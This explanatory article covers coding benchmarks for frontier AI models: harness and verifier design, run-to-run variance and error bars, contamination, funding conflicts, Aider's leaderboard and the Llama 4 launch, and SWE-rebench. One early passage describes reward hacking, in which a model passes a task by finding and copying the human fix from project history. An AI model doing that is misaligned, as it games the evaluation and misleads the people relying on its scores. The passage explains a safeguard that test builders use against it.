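# Independent coding benchmarks as a check on frontier AI model releases

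## What outside coding tests measure

AI companies publish benchmark results when they release a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Coding benchmarks mostly use ordinary programming jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The company usually runs the tests itself, and the results it publishes at release are launch scores. Other people then test the same model on a setup they control and publish outside scores. A benchmark maintainer is the person or team that builds a test, runs models on it and publishes the results.

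Benchmark maintainers include individual developers, university groups, start-ups and firms whose business is testing models. The groups overlap. For example, Snorkel AI (2026), a company, built its Senior SWE-Bench with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

### One task from start to finish

One task in Revelo's *SWE-Bench-Pro Hard* concerns openapi-python-client, an open-source program that reads a formal description of a web service and writes Python code for communicating with it. When one data type inherits from another, the program doesn't let it override the inherited properties, and where two definitions overlap, the program replaces one set of validation rules with the other instead of merging them. The model receives the repository (the project's folder of code) and a written request to fix this bug.

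A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions and runs it through the tasks. Many sources call all or part of this software the scaffold. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a simple harness. The model takes one action at a time and sees the output before taking the next. It can run commands, view and edit files, and apply patches. After each turn, the harness shows the model how many tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) it has left to use. Everything runs in a closed container with no network access, and Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the bug report because it contains the human fix. Finding and copying that fix would be reward hacking, which means passing without doing the work the task is meant to measure.

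After the model submits its change, the verifier, which is the tests or other grading procedure, determines whether the solution counts as correct. Revelo's task has two groups of tests. Twenty-one fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Another 186 already pass and should still pass afterward, which shows that the fix hasn't broken something else. In SWE-bench, the best-known collection of tasks in this format, the model never sees the tests and has to pass both groups, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Under that rule, a change that passed 206 of Revelo's 207 tests would fail.

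The tests are paired with a reference solution, a change known to be correct. Often it is the change accepted by the project's maintainer, the programmer who decides what code goes into an open-source project. In this case it runs to 549 lines across 14 files. The model's version can look quite different as long as it behaves the same way. However, Epoch AI warns that a model may restructure the code sensibly and still fail because it renamed a method that the tests call by its old name.

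A verifier can be wrong, so careful benchmark maintainers test it too. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) checked that every reference solution earned full marks and that an untouched repository earned zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy or adversarial patches that the grader has to classify correctly. Other maintainers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' work, to catch problems that tests can't, such as bloated code. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) describes averaging the marks of two judges from rival companies, partly to ease the worry that a judge favours models from its own family. Claude Opus 5 solves 62.1% of tasks when only the behavioural tests count, but 34.7% when quality counts as well.

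The wording of a request also affects scores. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) compared benchmark tasks with the prompts people type to coding agents. Requests that state the problem and little else make up 88% of real prompts but only 7% of benchmark problems. When Lee gave models the same tasks in realistic wording, their scores fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and some rankings changed.

### Why two honest runs differ

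The main result reported is usually pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, preferably averaged over repeated attempts. Two people can honestly measure the same model's pass@1 and get different results.

Part of the difference is luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, didn't help. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions.

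The number of attempts changes the score far more than luck does. One configuration in the same study solved 34.4% of tasks on the first try (pass@1), 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. Comparing one company's best-of-five score with another's pass@1 score therefore doesn't show which model is better.

The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A LessWrong post, *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four harnesses, while Gemini 3 Pro's varied by only 4.

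A common harness makes models easier to compare, but it may leave out something that one of them needs. A tailored harness is closer to what a paying user gets, but the score then measures the model and harness together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accepts both designs if the tester states which claim the test is meant to support. It also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of OpenAI's models through Codex, the company's own coding agent. OpenAI benefits when testers use the harness that suits its models, but given gaps of 11 and 15 points, it also has a fair complaint when they use a bare one.

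Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before and while answering. Higher effort costs more and usually raises the score, so a score is hard to interpret without its effort level. Sometimes even the tester doesn't know the real level. When Epoch AI called an open model through the reseller OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, never received the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

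Time limits and computing resources are easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, harness and tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed and changed only the computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher with the most generous setup than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and left scores within noise. Beyond that, models began to solve tasks they had failed before, because they could install large packages or run memory-intensive tests. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. It advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method of calibrating resources, and its version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour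 limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

Testers also leave out some tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines; OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters little. For one model that Epoch AI checked, the exclusions moved the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Other removals are deliberate. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two of them because their solutions had become public and two because of saturation, which means the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Testers can also drop a whole benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which lists a top score of 97%, carries a notice that the firm no longer runs the test on new models.

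The last source of difference is the service through which the tester calls the model. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and some hosts do it badly. Epoch AI found providers that refused requests under load, cut answers short, or allowed less output than they advertised. The makers of the Kimi models received so many reports of odd scores that they built a public checking tool. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a large share of the anomalies to users' wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Kimi's own service and other companies'. Epoch AI found that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. This is awkward for outside testers because people most want their results in the first days after a release.

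### What "independent" can mean

A test can be independent of the labs in some ways but not others.

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, the set that labs have quoted most, by having software developers screen the original SWE-bench. Other labs that run it are therefore using a test that a competitor prepared. The larger worry is contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or answers. Any lab can train on public code, deliberately or not, so some maintainers keep tasks private. Pigott released only 24 of his 100 tasks, and Snorkel AI keeps half of its 100 private. This means outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes.

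A public leaderboard may mix the maintainer's own runs with results that others submitted. The official SWE-bench board marks runs that its team performed or directly checked. In February 2026, the team reran the current models itself. The developer Simon Willison wrote about the rerun in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) because, he said, the labs hadn't reported these numbers themselves.

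Running agents for hours is expensive, and the labs have the money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI all give grants to pay for the leaderboard runs of Terminal-Bench, which ranks their models. Having several rivals as funders is better than having one, and Terminal-Bench publishes the data behind its results, which let someone on LessWrong reanalyse an earlier version. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a cleaner arrangement, in which non-profit testers get money from companies, governments and donors, can survive losing any one funder, and give the labs no board seats.

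The data company Mercor ran Claude Fable 5 on its own coding test before the public could use the model. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) appeared in launch week and reported a score of 65.5% (±6.2 points). Early access is the surest way to have an outside score ready when people are reading about a release. But it is also a favour from the lab, so a tester who wants it again has a reason to stay on good terms.

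Companies that maintain coding benchmarks can have a commercial interest in the results. Revelo sells AI labs training data for code generation and evaluations of unreleased models. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, also builds training data for coding, according to AI Engineer (2026). A benchmark on which every model struggles is also an advertisement for such firms. JetBrains has a different interest because it makes the coding agent Junie and has to choose which models to put in it. JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.7 on a private test, but Flash cost $1.24 a run and Opus cost $2.79. JetBrains has good reason to get these comparisons right because it pays for the models, but its results are about models inside Junie.

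### Runs, tasks and the margin of error

Even if a test passes on all of these counts, its score comes from a limited number of tasks, and some of the most realistic tests have very few.

Specific Labs released Real-SWE in September 2026. It built the benchmark from private production code licensed from companies, so contamination is much less of a worry. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a sample task in which a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service's rate for the buyer's destination, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers owe nothing in any case. The model has to work out from the code how these rules fit together. Specific Labs tested eight pairs of model and harness on ten tasks, running each pair eight times per task, for a total of 80 runs per pair. Claude Fable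 5.1 in Claude Code came first, with 31 successful runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI had 27 (33.8%), and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with a success rate of 16.2%.

The standard tool for judging such numbers is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an endless supply of similar tasks would give. For a pass rate p over n independent observations, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, it is

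SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) to either side. With p = 0.388 and n = 80, the error is about 5 points.

But the 80 runs aren't independent, because eight of them share each task. If a model always solves a task or always fails it, the seven extra runs add nothing, and only ten real observations remain. With n = 10 the same formula gives about 15 points. The truth lies between the two, and a correlation r says where: 0 if runs of the same task agree no more than chance, 1 if they always agree. For T tasks with k runs each, the error becomes

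SE = √( p(1 − p)/T × ( r + (1 − r)/k ) )

*Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* puts this correlation at 0.5 to 0.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nobody has published it for Real-SWE, but if its tasks behave alike, the leader's score looks like this:

| How far runs of one task agree | Standard error | 95% interval around 38.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance (r = 0) | 5 points | 28% to 49% |
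| As at the low end on Terminal-Bench (r = 0.5) | 12 points | 16% to 61% |
| As at the high end on Terminal-Bench (r = 0.8) | 14 points | 11% to 66% |
| Completely (r = 1) | 15 points | 9% to 69% |

Even these intervals are rough, since the method assumes a large number of tasks and ten is not large.

More runs per task would barely make Real-SWE's scores more precise. In Miller's example, where tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain, going from one run per task to four halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and even infinitely many runs would remove only two thirds of it. By the same formula, Real-SWE's eight runs already remove 58%. The last third comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. Counting every run as a separate observation therefore makes the intervals too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing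 models, also warns against this. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the mistake made the intervals half as wide as they should have been.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. That is correct for testing whether one agent beats another on the benchmark's 500 tasks. But a developer choosing a model wants to know how it will do on other tasks, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of tasks.

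When two models have faced the same tasks, a tester can compare them more precisely without running more tests, by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and calculating the error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5. Comparing task by task also shows differences that totals hide. In Ehrenberg's results, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks. All three solved only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one of them solved 55, so a team could still choose badly among models with equal totals.

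Pairing isn't enough to separate the two leaders on Real-SWE, which are 5 points apart. If runs of a task always agree and the leaders' scores correlate at 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from about 21 points to about 15. Specific Labs would need roughly 370 tasks, instead of its current ten, for a 5-point lead to be twice its standard error. Pigott ran 100 tasks five times each and still couldn't separate Claude Opus 5.5, at 67.3%, from GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7%.

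## Aider's leaderboard and the Llama 4 launch

Aider is an open-source program for writing code with a language model from the command line. The programmer types a request, the model replies with changes to the code, and Aider applies them to the files. Paul Gauthier, who wrote Aider, also built a benchmark to measure how well it worked with different models. Other developers used his results to judge new releases, and AI companies eventually cited the benchmark in their announcements.

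### A test for one tool

Aider has to recognise when a model wants to change a file and work out exactly what the change is. Even correct code is useless in Aider if the program can't read the form it comes in. Gauthier therefore compared several edit formats, the layouts a model has to use for its changes, in Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best with the simplest format, in which the model sent back a full copy of the file. In a later post on Aider's site, Gauthier explained that he reran the benchmark whenever he changed Aider's instructions to the models or the code that communicates with them, to make sure he had improved the program and not broken it.

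The benchmark consisted of 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a website where people practise programming. For each exercise, Aider gave the model a description of the problem and a file of unfinished functions, then ran tests to check its solution. Gauthier could use the same exercises to compare models from different companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3, he ran the benchmark on it and announced on Aider's blog that Claude 3 Opus was the best available model for this kind of work, ahead of all of OpenAI's models.

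By December 2024, the exercises in Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* had become too easy. The leaderboard ended with OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 84.2%, or 112 of 133 exercises. New leaders had been overtaking old ones by one or two exercises. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, could solve half of the set, so those exercises did little to distinguish newer models.

### How the polyglot test works

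On 21 December 2024 Gauthier replaced the Python test with a harder one, called polyglot, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Exercism had 697 problems in these languages, and seven leading coding models of the time tried them all. Of these problems, 258 were solved by all seven models and 66 by none. Gauthier kept the 225 that at most three models had solved. He wanted the top models of the day to score between about 5% and 50%, to leave room for better ones (Aider, 2024).

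Choosing problems this way put the seven models at a slight disadvantage, because a problem that one of them failed through bad luck was more likely to stay in. During the selection, the seven together produced 305 correct solutions to the 225 problems. In the scores Gauthier published, they had 339. He must have rerun at least some of the models, and they did a little better the second time, as one would expect. OpenAI's o1 wasn't among the seven, so it didn't have this disadvantage. It started in first place with 61.7%, already above the range Gauthier had planned for.

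In one example exercise from Steel.dev's *Aider*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard, a bookshop offers discounts to customers who buy several different books from a five-book series. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model receives the description and a list of files to change. It must keep the names of existing functions, since the tests call them, and it may use only standard libraries. Aider applies the model's edits and the harness runs the tests. If any test fails, the model receives the errors and gets a second attempt, with a reminder that the tests are correct and that it shouldn't change them. An exercise counts as solved if every test passes by the end of the second attempt.

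The main score therefore counts problems solved within two attempts, rather than one (pass@1), and the second attempt helps some models much more than others. In a mid-2025 copy of the board, OpenAI's o4-mini rises from 19.6% after one attempt to 72.0% after two, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from 40.9% to 72.9%. Their official scores are nearly equal, but Gemini was 21 points ahead on the first attempt. The second attempt is realistic for a programmer who has good tests and feeds the errors back to the model, but a programmer without tests would have noticed Gemini's lead on the first.

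The leaderboard separately scores how often models follow the edit format. In the "whole" format, the model returns the complete file, and in the "diff" format, it returns only the passages it wants to change. Diffs use fewer tokens and work with larger files, but models find them harder to write. Aider (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong model for its time, had trouble with them. If Aider can't read an edit, it sends the model an error message and requests a corrected copy, so a formatting mistake doesn't automatically fail the exercise. One version of ChatGPT-4o followed the format on only 64.4% of exercises but still solved 45.3%.

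The board lists the cost of running all 225 exercises next to each score. Aider's *Benchmark notes* cautions that these are best-effort figures based on prices at the time, but the differences are so large that the figures are still very informative. In the mid-2025 copy, o1 scored 61.7% for $186.50, and DeepSeek's March 2025 V3 model scored 55.1% for $1.12. No run in that copy cost more than o1's, which helps explain how one developer could keep the board going.

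Gauthier also published the harness, so anyone can run it. According to its instructions, on a mirror of Aider's code, the model, the edit format and the recorded version of the program should be enough to reproduce a result. But many rows are labelled "dirty", which means the program contained unrecorded changes when the test ran, so the recorded version isn't exactly the one that produced the score. Other people can also submit results, so a row on the official board may not be Gauthier's own run.

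### A lead of two exercises

Gauthier tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released it. With a budget of 32,000 tokens for reasoning, the model solved 64.9% of the exercises for $36.83. Willison reported in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* that it had taken first place. The previous leader was a pair of models, in which DeepSeek R1 worked out how to solve each exercise and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its plan into edits. Together they had scored 64.0% for $13.29.

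Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 146 exercises and the pair solved 144. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 0.9 points doesn't show which was better. Something as trivial as timeouts could have produced it. Five test runs timed out for the pair and one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and either slow code or a busy machine can cause a timeout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own had risen from 45.3% in December to 51.6% in January, a gain of 14 exercises with the same edit format. Gauthier had changed Aider in the meantime, so that gain wasn't all luck, but it was seven times the lead that decided first place in February.

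A later case shows how easily such an order can flip. In the mid-2025 copy of the board, o3 paired with GPT-4.1 has 82.7%, about 3 points ahead of o3 alone at 79.6%. In Steel.dev's copy of June 2026, the pair has 78.2%, about 3 points behind o3 alone at 81.3%.

The cost difference in February was much too large to be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 2.8 times as much as the pair, or about 25 cents per solved exercise against 9 cents. It was also faster, at 105 seconds per exercise against 252. The cost column, not the ranking, showed that a developer willing to wait had a good reason to stay with the second-place pair.

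### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on the first weekend of April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quoted, Meta said that Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and matched the new DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters (those used to process any one token). For coding, Meta relied on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, according to *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*.

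Aider's board has a run of Maverick dated 6 April, on a copy of the model hosted by Nvidia. It solved 35 of the 225 exercises. The same board has results for the models that Meta had named:

| Model | After one attempt | After two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental version) | 11.6% | 22.2% |
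| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 28.0% | 55.1% |

Maverick solved six fewer exercises than GPT-4o, a difference that could be luck. It solved 89 fewer than DeepSeek V3, more than nine times the standard error of the difference and too large to be luck, so the two weren't comparable at coding on this test.

Aider's result was one of several disappointments that week. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported on a long-story test by the fiction site Fiction.live, in which Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly with 120,000 tokens of text, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers also complained that Maverick was worse than its Chatbot Arena ranking had led them to expect. Some people accused Meta of training the model on benchmark answers.

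Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and said the company "would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on the services hosting the model. He said Meta had released Llama 4 as soon as it was ready, and that the hosts would need several days to get their versions working properly.

The hosting explanation is plausible. The Aider run took place during the period he described, on another company's servers. Epoch AI later found that hosts serve new models worse than established ones, which also supports his explanation. Differences in setup can change Aider scores substantially. In Aider's records, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, solved 8.0% of the polyglot exercises in one run and 16.4% in another four days later. The first run used the harder diff format and the second used the whole format, and the runs may also have used different hosts.

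But Maverick already had the easier edit format, and doubling its score would still have left it 24 points behind DeepSeek V3. The service also doesn't appear to have been badly broken during the run, since Maverick followed the edit format on 99.1% of exercises and never ran out of room for its answer. Those figures wouldn't reveal a subtler fault that made the model slightly less capable without garbling its output.

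Results from other testers in the same days are stronger evidence against the hosting explanation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave Maverick 49 points on its combined index of seven benchmarks, 4 points behind DeepSeek V3 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If faulty hosting had removed most of Maverick's coding score, it should have noticeably lowered its index score too, unless Artificial Analysis happened to use a much better host. The firm had to correct some of its Llama 4 results because its grader had been rejecting multiple-choice answers that began "The best answer is", not because of hosting. The correction raised the smaller model, Llama 4 Scout, from 36 to 43 points but Maverick only from 49 to 50.

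Running the exercises again after a week or two would have tested Al-Dahle's explanation directly. Meta could have done this cheaply on its own servers, since the harness was public. The mid-2025 copy of the board still lists the 6 April run, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many benchmarks, still lists the Aider score as 16%. The same page ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release. Most likely, Maverick was decent at question-answering tests but poor at editing code, and bad hosting explains at most part of its low Aider score.

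Aider's result doesn't refute Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on test answers. Contamination would produce high scores on famous benchmarks and a low score elsewhere, but so would a model's being better at some kinds of task than others. Aider's exercises were also public, so if Meta had trained on every benchmark answer it could find, Maverick should have scored higher than 15.6% on them. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Meta hasn't published the training data.

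Neither part of the reply explains the Arena ranking, which had a simpler cause.

### The variant on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Answers aren't checked for correctness, so a wrong answer can win because it reads well.

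Meta promoted Maverick's second place in LMArena's ranking, but the model that earned it, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one people could download. Meta acknowledged that it had used an experimental chat version. Within days of the launch, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The variant's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth place when LMArena's optional correction for length and formatting was applied. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

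LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The Decoder noted that scores were often very close and that older Qwen models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used every day. The two versions of Maverick therefore differ less than the 30-place drop suggests. But better hosting couldn't have changed the fact that Meta advertised a rating from a different model than the one it released.

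At the end of the month, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 68-page critique of the Arena. They found that a handful of companies could test many unreleased models privately and then choose which score to publish (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the run-up to Llama 4.

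Choosing the best of many variants raises a score in two ways. First, every score has some random error, and the highest score in a large group was probably raised by it. If 27 variants were all equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. Second, the variants really do differ, and the company keeps the one that voters like most.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* deals mainly with luck. It estimates that luck adds about 11 rating points for a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and argues that even this gain disappears as new votes come in. It says the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. This part of the reply is convincing, because new votes do correct a lucky start.

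More votes don't correct the other effect. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true only if the answers visitors prefer are also the better answers. The experimental Maverick is a reason to doubt it, since visitors will still like long answers with emoticons after another 3,000 votes. Willison had similarly complained that LMArena's first, shorter response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and not disclose the ones that did poorly.

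The two sides also disagreed about how evenly the Arena treats companies. The critics found that Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in far more comparisons than others, and that LMArena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to make the site more enjoyable. It denied favouring large companies and said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It noted that Cohere, where several of the critics work, had tested nine unreleased models there since January. Those critics had an interest in the outcome but also firsthand knowledge of the process, and the paper says openly that their experience of submitting models led to the study.

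LMArena promised to mark retired models and to state that every company may test several variants. If a company has tested more than ten at once, the winning variant's score will be provisional until it receives 2,000 new votes. This again corrects only for scores that were high by luck. Willison had asked for a note on each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and the scores of those it didn't release, but LMArena's list of changes doesn't include one. LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but in April it had published one for a model that wasn't available.

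A benchmark like Aider's scores code by running tests, so emoticons and similar flattery don't raise a model's score. Selective reporting still can, because anyone can download the exercises, run twenty versions of a model on them in private and announce only the best result.

### A launch score made with Aider's test

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) opens with scores of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Aider's polyglot test. Gauthier had built the polyglot test to help maintain his own program, and OpenAI was now reporting it alongside the best-known test in the field. Other companies used it too. AI Stats' *Aider Polyglot* lists a self-reported 80% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026.

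The 88% is a launch score, since OpenAI produced it, even though the test came from outside the company. The official board later had GPT-5 at 88.0% too. Because the board also accepts results from other people, this agreement is good evidence for OpenAI's figure only if someone outside OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI's announcement includes results for its older models, and most of them can be compared with the mid-2025 board. All of these runs used the diff format, and the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, ran at high effort:

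| Model | OpenAI's figure | Aider's board |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| o4-mini | 58.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.6% | 32.4% |

Three of the four results agree to within a point. The result for o4-mini differs by 14 points, or 31 exercises, and the stated settings don't explain why. OpenAI's figure is lower, so the company wasn't inflating this model's score. OpenAI gives o4-mini's successor, GPT-5 mini, 71.6%. That is 13 points above o4-mini's score in OpenAI's table but no higher than o4-mini's score on Aider's board. OpenAI may well have measured both models the same way, which would make its own comparison fairer, but its announcement didn't tell readers that a different figure existed.

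Contamination is a problem for any score on this test. Gauthier put the 225 exercises in a public repository in December 2024, and Exercism had published the problems well before that, along with many learners' solutions. Any model trained on a large share of the internet has probably seen some of them. Exposure alone didn't seem to supply the answers, since GPT-4o solved fewer than a quarter of the exercises at the end of 2024. But once companies began to advertise their scores, they had a reason to train models on this type of exercise, which they could do without using the test's answers. Between December 2024 and August 2025 the top score rose from 61.7% to 88%. Models improved a great deal in those months, but Gauthier kept no private exercises for comparison, so we don't know how much of the rise came from familiarity with Exercism.

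### The board since 2025

GPT-5's score of 88% left 27 exercises unsolved. Gauthier had given up the Python test when 21 remained, so the polyglot test came close to saturation in under eight months. The effect is visible in Steel.dev's copy of the board, where GPT-5 scored 81.3% for $10.37 at low effort, 86.7% for $17.69 at medium and 88.0% for $29.08 at high. Going from medium to high effort cost $11 more and solved three more exercises.

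That copy dates from 8 June 2026, ten months after the release of GPT-5, and GPT-5 was still in first place. The newest model among the top fifteen entries was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025 according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*. The leaderboard therefore gained at least one result after that date, but updates for leading models seem to have stopped afterwards, because any of the stronger models released over the next eight months would almost certainly have beaten the lowest score in the top fifteen, 72.0%.

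Development of the program itself continued for longer. Aider's *Release history* records support for Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, none of which appear among the board's top entries. The newest packaged version, 0.86.2, came out on 12 February 2026, according to SkillBench. Its download page, Aider's *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, still recommends Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

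## SWE-rebench: tasks newer than the models

Aider's exercises had been on the internet for years before most of the models tested on them existed. One way to avoid contamination is to test each model on problems posed after it was trained. A team at Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI, built the SWE-rebench benchmark on this idea. The team keeps collecting recent code changes from open-source projects, turns them into tasks and runs new models on them. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NeurIPS conference, describes how the team automated this work.

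### From bug report to task

SWE-rebench builds its tasks from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Users open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it and it resolved a single issue, modified between 1 and 15 files, and changed both code and tests. About 153,400 remained. The changes to the tests became the verifier, and the rest became the reference solution.

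The tests only run if the project is installed with the right versions of all the software it depends on. People worked out these versions by hand for SWE-bench, which is one reason it covers so few projects. Badertdinov and colleagues instead used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to read each project's installation files, write up to three sets of instructions, and correct them from the error messages when they failed. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The benchmark excludes the rest, so it probably favours projects that are easy to install.

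The pipeline then runs the tests before and after applying the reference solution, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails before and all of them pass afterwards. The final set has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, about one in seven of the tasks that had reached the installation stage.

These checks show that a solution exists, but a task can still be unfair. The issue may leave out something that the tests demand, or the tests may reject a correct solution because it differs from the original. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a Qwen model to imitate the judgements of the developers who had screened SWE-bench Verified, then compared its answers with theirs on 413 examples it hadn't seen. The last column here gives the accuracy of a filter that always chose the more common answer:

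| Question | Trained model | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the task take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Do the tests check the fix fairly? | 67% | 56% |
| Is the issue clear? | 79% | 80% |

This filter is weak. It was wrong about the tests in a third of cases, and on clarity it was no more accurate than giving every task the same label. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which can lower scores. But an impossible task lowers every model's score equally, so it distorts the ranking less than the scores.

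### How the leaderboard works

The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. The Nebius team runs every model itself, using the same simple harness and instructions for each, with the settings its developer recommends. The model works one command at a time and can process at most 128,000 tokens at once.

A shared harness also tests whether a model can follow its rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model made for programming, solved only 3.2% of the tasks from March and April 2025. It often invented the output of its commands or got stuck repeating formatting errors. Models then had to type commands as plain text, even if their developers had trained them to use built-in tool calls. The team added support for tool calls in June 2025.

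Each model attempts every task five times. The leaderboard shows the average success rate (pass@1), the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and a standard error. According to SWE-rebench, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the 57 tasks from February 2026, with a pass@1 of 65.3% and a standard error of 0.66 points. It solved 40 tasks at least once, for a pass@5 of 70.2%, and solved 34 of those on all five attempts.

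The published standard error covers only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 57 tasks, and Opus 4.6 had the same outcome in all five attempts on 51 of them. Including the variation from the choice of tasks raises the standard error to about 6 points, nine times the published figure. Twelve entries on the February leaderboard were within 6 points of the top score.

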